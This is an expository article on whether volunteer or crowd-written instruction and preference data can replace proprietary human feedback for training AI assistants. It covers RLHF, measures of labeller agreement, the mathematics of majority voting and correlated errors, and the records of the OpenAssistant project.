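# Crowd-written instruction data as a substitute for proprietary human feedback

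## Human feedback data and the people who produce it

Human feedback consists of the answers and judgements that people produce to teach an AI assistant how to respond. It takes two forms. Instruction data pair requests with good answers, which a model learns to imitate. Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same request a person judged better, or contain ratings that imply it. Companies that build assistants buy most of this material and keep it private. Feedback that a company owns or controls and does not release is called proprietary. Other groups have collected human feedback openly, including OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote a multilingual dataset released in April 2023. The question is whether open data, especially from volunteers, can replace proprietary feedback.

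Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. A model at that stage continues text instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which such a model might follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Post-training is everything that turns this model into an assistant, and it originally relied on human feedback.

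### The InstructGPT method

Most later work starts from a three-step method that OpenAI published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a labelling company. They applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT.

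In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors also wrote most of the requests, because few customers were sending GPT-3 instruction-like prompts yet.

The second step uses preference data. For each of about 33,000 requests, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers that the model had generated. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the number of pairs runs far ahead of the number of requests. (It also runs ahead of the information. Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were independent, the model overfitted in a single pass.)

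The invented records below show what a single item of each kind might hold.

| Field | Instruction record | Preference record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty. | Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty. |
| Answer | Rain washes tiny bits of salt out of rocks, and rivers carry them to the sea. The sun dries up water but leaves the salt behind. | A: Rivers carry salt from rocks into the sea, and it stays there when the water dries up. B: Seawater contains about 35 grams of dissolved salts per kilogram, chiefly sodium and chloride ions. |
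| Judgement | none | A is better than B |
| Human's part | wrote the answer | read two machine-written answers and chose |

The preference label records only that answer A suits this request better than answer B, and neither answer is false. The person who gave the label did not have to write anything. Much of the appeal of preference data is that telling a better answer from a worse one is easier than writing a good one.

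From such choices OpenAI trained a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons from the 1950s:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose A 82% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B, in which case the training step pushes the two scores towards each other. A careless label therefore does real damage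 on pairs where the model was right and confident, though this example doesn't show how much of that damage remains after averaging over thousands of labels.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answers about 31,000 more requests, which have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want and training can exploit its errors. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

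The small amount of data had a large effect. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

Training recipes have changed since InstructGPT. Lambert describes Tülu 3, a fully documented recipe from 2024, which used about a million instruction examples, most of them machine-written, then about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some teams skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on preference pairs. The human data companies still want is mostly new requests, work on the hardest problems, and preferences on matters that no program can check. A volunteer project that matched the InstructGPT data today would therefore have matched what companies bought in 2022, a much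 easier target than what they buy in 2026.

Lambert reports that preference data work best when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a close relative of it, but acknowledges that the evidence is not well documented. If this is right, a released preference dataset becomes less useful as models change, because its answers come from whichever models its makers had available. Good human-written answers do not depend on any model in this way, so a one-off public collection should replace purchased instruction data more easily than purchased preference data.

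### Measuring whether labellers agree

People who compare answers often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, which sounds respectable until one remembers that two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each person kept their own mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both choices were equally common, 73% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.46.

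Take two invented people, Ana and Ben, who each judge the same 100 pairs of answers.

| | Ben: A better | Ben: tie | Ben: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: A better | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Ana: tie | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Ana: B better | 2 | 8 | 30 |

They agree on 30 + 4 + 30 = 64 pairs. Each of them chose "A better" 40% of the time, "tie" 20% and "B better" 40%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.36. Kappa is (0.64 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.44.

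This treats every disagreement as equally bad, which seems wrong, because "A better" contradicts "B better" but is only one step from a tie. The quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale and compares the total with the total expected by chance. Ana and Ben have 32 disagreements of one step (32 × 1) and 4 of two steps (4 × 4), so their total is 48. Chance would give 32 of each, for a total of 32 + 128 = 160. The weighted kappa is 1 − 48/160 = 0.70.

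The same 100 pairs of judgements thus give 64%, 0.44 or 0.70, depending on the measure, so anyone comparing an open dataset with a bought one has to check which measure was reported for each. Raw agreement can even rank two groups of judges in the wrong order. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people comparing the helpfulness of answers agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. Two AI judges making the same kind of comparison agreed 84% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.44 because their lopsided verdicts made chance agreement more likely.

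Filtering also affects reported agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.89 for an NVIDIA dataset with a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to +3 (second answer much better). The researchers had collected three to five labels per item, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded items where even those three were far apart. This is a sensible way to build a dataset, but the 0.89 describes only the filtered data, so it is not comparable with the 73% for OpenAI's contractors, which is a raw agreement rate.

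### Five sources of feedback

Volunteers give feedback without pay and know that they are contributing to a dataset. OpenAssistant is the main example.

Crowdworkers produce human feedback data for pay on open task platforms and receive little screening or training. Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset, one of the first general collections of preference data, came from such workers.

Vendor-managed workers are also paid, but a labelling company selects, trains and checks them. The requirements for specialised work can be strict. The people who labelled science questions for Wang and colleagues needed a relevant degree, and those who labelled code needed software engineering experience.

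Ordinary users leave feedback when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two chatbot answers. They want an answer and may not be thinking about a dataset. Their requests are valuable too. OpenAI customers wrote about 80% of the requests used to train the InstructGPT reward model, although they judged none of the answers.

The fifth source is AI feedback, in which a model writes the answer or makes the judgement in place of a person. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's labels are consistent but systematically biased.

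Writers use the word "crowd" for both of the first two of these sources, unpaid enthusiasts and people working quickly through paid tasks. The two groups have quite different motives and incentives to cut corners, so a result about crowdworkers is at best indirect evidence about volunteers.

The word "open" causes a similar confusion because it describes a dataset's licence, not who did the work. Anyone can use the NVIDIA dataset for free, even commercially, but two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied its more than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. A good model trained on it would show that released data can compete with unreleased data, but not whether volunteers can produce data as good as the vendors' labellers do.

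OpenAI's 40 contractors are hard to place in this scheme. Some came from an open marketplace, but OpenAI tested them, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so their work is closer to vendor data than to crowdworker data. The screening test measured how well candidates agreed with the researchers and how they handled sensitive text. As a check, Ouyang and colleagues hired people from the same suppliers without screening them. This group agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group (77% against 73%) and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. These results are only mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to use unscreened labellers, because people can agree on a mistake and these were still paid workers from the same suppliers.

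Managers and clients often choose the values that annotators apply, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. OpenAI, for example, instructed its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could correctly prefer one answer under the first instructions and a different one under the second. A volunteer project that wants to match bought data therefore has to write and enforce instructions as well as find people.

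### What "substitute" could mean

Four different claims hide in the statement that volunteer data can substitute for proprietary feedback, and each needs its own test.

In the narrowest sense, volunteers can substitute for paid labellers if they make the intended judgement as often on the same items. Comparing both groups' labels with careful expert labels tests this directly. Kappa between labellers is cheaper and more common, but it measures consistency and can miss errors that all the labellers share.

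Equal coverage means that the data span the same range of tasks, languages and kinds of people. Ouyang and colleagues in effect tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks, with about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. They attribute this to public collections favouring tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The proprietary data also had gaps. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and the contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Volunteers might well provide better coverage of other languages.

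Most developers care whether crowd-written data can train a model as good as one trained on proprietary feedback. The cleanest test is to train the same starting model twice, changing only the feedback, and compare the two assistants. Label quality alone doesn't determine the result, because labeling errors may average out in training, and well-labeled data can still produce a worse model if the requests were too easy. The result also depends on who judges the assistants and which requests are used to compare them.

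The last test is whether a substitute can achieve the same result at a cost that an outsider, such as a university group or a small company, can afford. Here AI feedback competes with volunteers. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI-generated preference data at equal budgets, training three small open models on each. The AI-generated data reached high win rates for $200 to $400. Human data needed $13,000 to overtake it on helpfulness, did so for only two of the three models, and never caught up on summarisation. The exact gap is uncertain because an AI judge decided the wins and the human price of $1.30 per item is an estimate from an older crowdworker project. But that price is roughly 130 times the price of an AI-generated item, so the estimate would have to be very wrong to reverse the result at small budgets.

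That $1.30 covers only the labeller's pay. Using volunteers removes that expense, but the project still has to pay for recruiting them, building the software and checking their work.

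## Theory: when many ordinary labels can replace an expert one

A project that cannot afford experts can ask several ordinary people the same question and keep the majority answer. Under favourable conditions, a handful of mediocre labels combined this way is as good as one good label. Simple arithmetic shows where those conditions fail.

### Majority votes

Suppose three labellers each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and one person's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, since any of the three could be the one who errs. Adding these, the majority is right 78% of the time. For any odd number n of labellers with accuracy p, the formula is

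P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labellers are right.

| Accuracy of each labeller | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 37% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The majority vote of nine independent labellers who are each right 70% of the time is about as accurate as one expert who is right 90% of the time, and fifteen such labellers match an expert who is right 95% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

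By 2008, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had made cheap labels easy to buy, and two papers that year examined the idea for machine learning. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O’Connor and colleagues (2008) took five language tasks that experts had already labelled and collected ten crowdworker labels for every item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82, or about a tenth of a cent each.

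In one task, people rated headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The average rating from four crowdworkers agreed with the experts about as well as a single expert did. Matching an expert took two crowdworkers for anger and nine for surprise, and ten were not enough for fear. In another task, people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Ten workers' combined votes matched the expert labels 89.7% of the time, slightly below the 91% to 96% agreement among experts. In a third, workers chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages. Their majority vote matched the official answer in all but one passage, where they voted nine to one against an official answer that was wrong.

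With a fixed budget, a project also has to choose between getting more labels for items it already has and labeling new ones. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, simulated this choice on 12 datasets with known labels. They flipped labels at random, trained decision trees on the result, and tested them on clean data. When only 60% of labels were right and a new example cost three times as much as a label, combining five labels per example by vote beat using one label on 11 datasets and tied on the other. When new examples were free, neither choice was always better. On a mushroom dataset, extra labels helped more when labels were 60% accurate and the model already had 100 examples, but new examples helped more when labels were 80% accurate and it had 50.

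Choosing which items got more votes also helped. When labels were 60% accurate, Sheng and colleagues got an average model accuracy of 73.7% by spreading extra labels evenly, and 79.5% by sending them to examples on which both the existing votes and the model were uncertain. A volunteer project can do this easily, since its software decides what each volunteer sees next. However, the simulation assumed that all labellers were equally accurate on every item and that their errors were independent, and the researchers expected neither assumption to hold for real people.

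### Questions that most people get wrong

In the 45% row of the table, adding votes makes the majority less accurate, because each person is right less than half the time. The majority is right 37% of the time with eleven votes and only about 16% with 101. This can happen when a project asks laypeople a specialist question and one of the answers rests on a popular misconception. If they were only guessing, the majority would be right 50% of the time, however many people voted.

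A good average can hide the problem. If labellers are right 95% of the time on easy items and 45% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, their overall accuracy is 70%, the same as in the first example. But three votes raise it to only 71% instead of 78%, and with eleven votes it falls to 68% instead of rising to 92%. The extra votes improve accuracy on the easy items, where it was already high, and reduce it on the hard ones. Before relying on votes, a project therefore needs some expert answers to measure its labellers' accuracy on each type of question.

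When labellers differ enough in skill, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best of them. With accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, a three-person majority is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best labeller alone. With accuracies of 65%, 70% and 75%, the majority is right 78.5% of the time, more often than the best labeller. A volunteer project that attracts one expert in a subject therefore wastes that person's knowledge if it lets two amateurs outvote them.

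### Correlated errors

People who share a background, or who read the same ambiguous instructions, tend to make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two labellers' errors, and v the variance of a single vote (coded as 1 if right and 0 if wrong). The average of n votes then has variance v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n. For independent votes it would be v / n. Setting the first expression equal to v / n_eff gives the effective number of votes:

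n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten votes at ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7, independent votes. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so no crowd with this correlation is equivalent to more than about 3.3 independent votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed the same problem for numerical estimates and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

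The effect on accuracy is less obvious. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation that treats the number of correct votes as normally distributed. For labellers who are each 70% accurate, with ρ = 0.3, it predicts a majority accuracy of 76% with ten votes and 79% with unlimited votes. But *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number limits only the precision of the vote share. The accuracy of the majority depends on why the errors are correlated. In the three crowds below, each labeller is 70% accurate, and the last two crowds have practically the same correlation, 0.3.

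| Crowd | 3 votes | 11 votes | Endless crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 78% | 92% | 100% |
| On 30% of items, everyone copies one person | 76% | 86% | 91% |
| Half the items easy (95%), half hard (45%) | 71% | 68% | 50% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that an infinitely large crowd fails on exactly those items where something the voters share leaves each of them below 50% accuracy. The last column follows from this theorem. In the copying crowd, this happens when the copied person is wrong, on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items. In the mixed crowd, it happens on every hard item. A project therefore learns little from the correlation alone and has to look at the items that labellers get wrong together.

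Political theorists have had to weaken Condorcet's conclusion for the same reason. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove, under more defensible premises, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Even this weaker result depends on its premises, since the mixed crowd in the table does worse with eleven votes than with three.

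Correlated errors are also a problem for AI feedback. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine AI models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. On the main dataset, their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

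Kohli lists higher effective numbers for people, from 4.0 to 5.8 on the study's three datasets. That is encouraging for human crowds, but I would not rely on it, because an effective number also rises with the size of the panel. The study also took the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most people share could not count as an error.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

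Votes from better labellers should count for more, but a project with no answer key cannot check their accuracy directly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient. They used the pattern of agreement among the clinicians to estimate each one's error rates.

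Take three invented labellers, Cleo, Dan and Eva, who answer many two-choice questions with independent errors. Cleo agrees with Dan 58% of the time and with Eva 58% of the time, while Dan and Eva agree 52% of the time. Write each person's accuracy as (1 + s) / 2, so that s is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which works out to a probability of (1 + s₁s₂) / 2. The three agreement rates therefore give:

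- Cleo's s × Dan's s = 0.16
- Cleo's s × Eva's s = 0.16
- Dan's s × Eva's s = 0.04

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64 for the square of Cleo's s. Her s is 0.8 and her accuracy 90%, while Dan and Eva come out at 60%. (Flipping the sign of every s fits equally well, so the method has to assume that labellers are generally better than chance.)

These accuracies determine how to weigh the votes. If Cleo chooses A and the other two choose B, the odds for A are (0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4)², or 4 to 1, assuming A and B were equally likely at the start. A simple majority would have picked B. Over all questions, the majority is right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. The weighted vote matches Cleo's own accuracy because Dan and Eva together can never outweigh her.

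With more labellers and categories, the usual procedure starts from a provisional answer key, such as the majority votes. It estimates each labeller's error rates against that key, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the full model, which gives each labeller a table of the probabilities that they will record each category, given the true one. The model can therefore detect a labeller who is usually careful but regularly confuses two particular categories. They also warn that the standard procedure often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which is implausible, and they add mild prior assumptions to prevent this.

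The method is hard to apply to volunteers because many of them may label only a few items. Dan and Eva's 52% agreement is two points above chance, but even with 100 shared items the sampling error is about five points. The basic model also assumes that a labeller is equally accurate on easy and hard questions, an assumption that *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) tries to remove.

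Correlated errors do more damage because the method infers accuracy from agreement. Torrance (1994) found that the method underestimates the error rates of observers who make the same mistakes and overestimates those of independent observers in the same group. People who share a misconception would therefore gain weight at the expense of the one person who knows better. Among Kohli's AI judges, reliability weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

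A small set of expert-labelled items helps when workers' errors are less correlated. Snow and colleagues used such items to estimate each crowdworker's reliability and weighted the votes accordingly. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0% on the sentence task and 3.4% on a task about the order of events.

### Random flips and shared bias in preference data

Preference data add a complication, because there may be no single right answer. Suppose that 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and that carelessness flips a share e of the labels at random. A recorded vote for A is either a real preference for A that survived or a preference for B that got flipped:

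recorded preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, this gives 0.68. A is still favored, as it will be for any flip rate below 50%, but by a smaller margin. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Strong preferences shrink the most, so a true 99% becomes 79% and the score difference drops from 4.60 to 1.35. A reward model trained on such labels can rank answers correctly while assigning far too little confidence to clear cases. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) observed this pattern in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* when they deliberately flipped labels.

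More data can make up for randomly flipped labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a method that trains an assistant directly on preference pairs and corrects for a known flip rate, e. They proved that the error is at most proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e) and to 1 / √n, where n is the number of pairs. Keeping that bound fixed requires 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as clean labels would. If vendor labellers flipped 10% of labels and volunteers 30%, the volunteers would need to label four times as many pairs. The bound applies to a simplified class of models, so the real ratio could differ, but a project that pays nothing per label could readily collect four times as many.

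The same rule gives a rough estimate of when voting is worthwhile. Volunteers with a 30% flip rate need 6.25 pairs with one label each to match one pair judged by a flawless labeller. If three volunteers vote on each pair, the error rate falls to 21.6% and the requirement to 3.1 pairs, but those pairs take 9.3 labels. Voting is therefore cheaper once preparing a new pair costs about as much as a label, which agrees with the general pattern that Sheng and colleagues found.

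Shared bias can reverse the majority preference. Suppose 60% of people would prefer a short answer if they judged only its content, a score difference of 0.41, but everyone's liking for length adds 0.8 to the longer answer's score. The recorded preference for the short answer falls to 40%, whereas random flips at a rate of 20% would only have reduced it to 56%. Collecting a million more labels from the same people would make the 40% estimate more precise without removing the bias. Recruiting people with different biases or changing the instructions would help.

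Lambert's rule of thumb about human labels would put volunteers on the favorable side of this distinction, but the noise in human labels is not uniform. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that preference errors depend on the item, with complex or ambiguous requests producing more disagreement. Estimates from the formula for random flips are therefore most over-optimistic for the requests companies now pay the most for.

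Majority voting can also distort preferences. If people split 80 to 20 on a matter of taste, the majority of eleven voters will favour the popular answer 99% of the time, so a dataset that stores only the winner makes opinion look nearly unanimous. Storing every vote avoids this, and it can also help when there is a right answer. Sheng and colleagues found that when labels were 60% accurate, training on all the answers, each weighted by its share of the votes, did at least as well as training on the majority label and usually better.

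### Votes and written answers

None of this arithmetic carries over directly to instruction data, because a project can average ten ratings but has to choose one of ten explanations of a tax rule. The chosen explanation can only be as good as the best available writer can make it. Snow and colleagues deliberately limited their tasks to multiple-choice and numerical answers, so their ratio of four crowdworkers to one expert is not evidence about essay writing.

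The advantage of selection over voting is that a single knowledgeable person can be enough, whereas in a vote among ten people that person would have only one vote in ten. If one volunteer in ten can answer a specialist question correctly, ten volunteers will produce at least one correct answer 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

But someone still has to recognise the correct draft. If the project does this 80% of the time when there is one, its overall success rate is 52%. Even a 90% chance of getting at least one correct draft would take 22 drafts, each far more work than a vote. A vendor that finds one qualified writer avoids most of this work. Volunteers are therefore better placed to replace purchased judgements than purchased expert writing, even though written answers keep their value longer.

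Editing can somewhat improve the best answer that volunteers can produce. Two incomplete drafts may together contain all the necessary facts, and a third volunteer who knows which parts to keep can combine them into an answer better than either.

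## Project records: what volunteers wrote and what they left out

OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write answers as well as judge them, so its records show how much of each kind of work people will do without pay. LAION, a German non-profit, ran a website where anyone could sign up and do small tasks. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

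### How OpenAssistant divided the work

The volunteers built conversation trees, writing the messages of both the "prompter" and the "assistant". A tree starts with an opening prompt, which can have several competing answers. Each answer can lead to a follow-up message from the prompter, which can again have several answers. Any path from the opening prompt down to a later message reads as an ordinary conversation.

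Nobody had to write a whole conversation. Volunteers either picked a type of task or let the website draw one at random, with more weight on whatever the project needed most. If someone left after ten minutes, the project kept everything they had done and another person took the next step. There were five types of task:

- writing an opening prompt
- replying as the assistant, which often meant looking things up first
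- replying as the prompter, for example with a follow-up question or a change of direction
- labelling a message as spam or not, flagging problems such as hate speech or personal information, and rating qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and politeness
- ranking two or more answers to the same message

The guidelines told volunteers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to ignore length. An answer that admitted ignorance was supposed to rank below a correct answer but above a wrong one.

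Each new tree began with a review, in which several volunteers labelled the opening prompt. If they judged it to be spam or otherwise unsuitable, the tree ended there. Otherwise, the website handed out reply and labelling tasks until the tree reached its target size. The tree was complete once volunteers had also ranked the competing answers. The project changed its settings along the way. The published settings were nine messages per tree, at most two answers to any message, three reviews of each message and three rankings of each set of answers. The website also deleted replies that collected more than four red flags, and halted a tree if more than 25 people skipped replying to one of its messages.

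Volunteers earned points instead of wages. They got more for writing an assistant reply than for an opening prompt, but much of the reward came later and depended on other volunteers. A reply kept earning points if others ranked it highly and lost points if they marked it as spam. Daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards displayed the totals.

Moderators, who were also volunteers, had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard. It listed the users with the most negative labels, reports and down-votes, so a few moderators could find the worst offenders among thousands of people. They could delete a single message or everything a user had written. In a sample of 74,781 messages in five languages, 3,422 (about one in 22) had failed review or been removed by a moderator. An automatic toxicity detector gave the deleted messages an average obscenity score of 1.97%, against 0.57% for the ones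 that stayed. Both scores are low, and Kilcher and colleagues suggest that many deletions were for factual errors or bad grammar. Deleting a message also removed every reply beneath it, including good ones.

The last step was to merge the rankings into one. With three or more answers, majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, if four people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B, then B beats C by 7 to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. OpenAssistant used a variant of Tideman's method, which accepts the most lopsided results first and skips any result that would complete a cycle. In this example, it accepts B over C and A over B, skips C over A, and returns the order A, B, C. With only three rankings of two answers, as in the published settings, the method reduces to a majority vote of three. The merged ranking does not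 show whether that vote was unanimous.

### Six prompts for every finished conversation

Of the 66,497 trees, only 10,968 were complete, and 52,159 contained only an opening prompt. The project had planned for this, so it was not a sign of mass abandonment. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the project used a lottery to choose which ones would go forward, while the rest waited. The complete trees averaged 8.4 messages each and contained 57% of all messages.

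The published settings allow a rough count of the messages in one tree. If an opening prompt gets two answers, each answer gets one follow-up, and each follow-up gets two answers, the tree has nine messages.

| Work on one nine-message tree | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Writing the opening prompt | 1 |
| Writing assistant replies | 6 |
| Writing follow-ups as the prompter | 2 |
| Reviewing nine messages, three times each | 27 |
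| Ranking three pairs of answers, three times each | 9 |
| Total | 45 |

At 45 tasks per tree, the complete trees would account for about 490,000 of the 625,000 tasks, which is plausible because volunteers also wrote the waiting prompts and worked on unfinished trees. Opening prompts made up about 11% of all tasks, compared with the 2% or so expected at that rate. Finishing the 52,159 waiting trees would have taken more than two million further tasks, over three times as many as the volunteers had done in total.

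Volunteers are happy to ask questions, and a project that lets them choose their tasks will end up with far more questions than it can answer. Each opening prompt needs so many other tasks that there will be an enormous surplus even if only one task in ten is writing a prompt. The surplus therefore doesn't show that volunteers avoid harder work. Many told the project that replying as the assistant was the most enjoyable task, even though it was also the most demanding.

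They wrote a lot of these replies, too. The dataset has 69,614 assistant messages. Kilcher and colleagues count 8,576 messages in the whole dataset as synthetic, meaning machine-written. Even if all of those were assistant messages, people would still have written about 61,000, more than four times the number of answers that OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT. Volunteers can clearly match that early purchase in quantity. (Whether they can match its quality is a separate matter, and so is how many volunteers secretly pasted in answers from ChatGPT, which the rules forbade.)

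Volunteers did more judging than writing. The release contains 152,867 human-written messages, and the other roughly 470,000 tasks were labelling, ranking, and writing messages that moderators later deleted. It's hard to tell how much this reflects what volunteers liked doing, since the website steered them towards whatever tasks the conversation trees needed.

OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly ranked answers that other volunteers had written, because the project already needed those rankings for quality control, whereas OpenAI's labellers ranked answers from a model. If Lambert is right that preference data work best when they rank answers from the model being trained, OpenAssistant's rankings are less useful. Kilcher and colleagues suspected this when their own reinforcement learning brought smaller gains than OpenAI's.

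The unanswered prompts still have some value. OpenAssistant released all of its opening prompts as a separate collection, and developers can have a model or a paid expert answer them. Companies still want new prompts from people, although Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who created HelpSteer3, consider OpenAssistant's simple and not very diverse.

### Who the volunteers were and why the project closed

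Volunteers completed an average of 46 tasks each, but the number varied widely. Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant share of the dataset, and warn that it probably over-represents their values and interests. This weakens the case for a crowd as a source of many independent opinions, because ten people who each write a thousand messages influence the data at least as much as ten thousand people who each write one.

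Publicity also affected who volunteered. English came first because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of machine-learning enthusiasts, and Spanish came second because well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community promoted the project.

The best-known description of OpenAssistant's volunteers comes from a survey that the project announced on its Discord chat server. Of the 270 people who answered, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. Ziems and colleagues apply these figures to all the volunteers, as Kilcher and colleagues do at one point, but the respondents were only about 2% of the total. People who used Discord and were active when the survey went out were more likely to answer, so the website's full user base could have been more balanced or less so. With a gap this large, it would still be surprising if women made up close to half.

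In the same survey, over 95% of respondents were glad to have contributed, and 41% had never contributed to a community project before. Only 62% found the tasks enjoyable and engaging, and 41% found them repetitive. The survey probably missed people who tried the website once and gave up, so all of these figures are likely too favorable.

Yannic Kilcher, the project's founder, announced in a video on 24 October 2023 that OpenAssistant was shutting down, about nine months after it began. The software developer Willison gives two reasons in *OpenAssistant is Completed*. The team felt that it had succeeded, because other groups were already using the data to train models, and it could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. LAION published a final dataset, oasst2, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

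The second reason is more informative for anyone planning a successor. The organising had to continue for as long as data came in. This is more manageable for a project that collects data once and stops, so the problem is worse for preference data, which needs ongoing collection, than for instruction data.

Keeping volunteers is a problem elsewhere too. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, cite earlier research on Hugging Face in which users gathered around each new model at its release, then soon moved on to the next. The comparison is loose because those users were mostly trying out models, not labelling data. But OpenAssistant's charts show new members arriving in waves after YouTube videos about the project, and a project that depends on such bursts of attention has to finish its work before interest fades.

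### Tasks: short questions and few documents

OpenAssistant covers a wide range of subjects but apparently a narrower range of tasks. An automatic analysis of its English messages found 33 topics, including cooking, biology, music and quantum physics.

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA report that models trained on the data performed poorly at rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting information, and closed question answering, in which the answer has to come from a supplied text. They then built a dataset, also called HelpSteer, that deliberately favoured these tasks. Its requests average 2,492 characters, compared with 398 in OpenAssistant, while its answers average 497, compared with 396. Most of the extra length is therefore reference text pasted into the requests.

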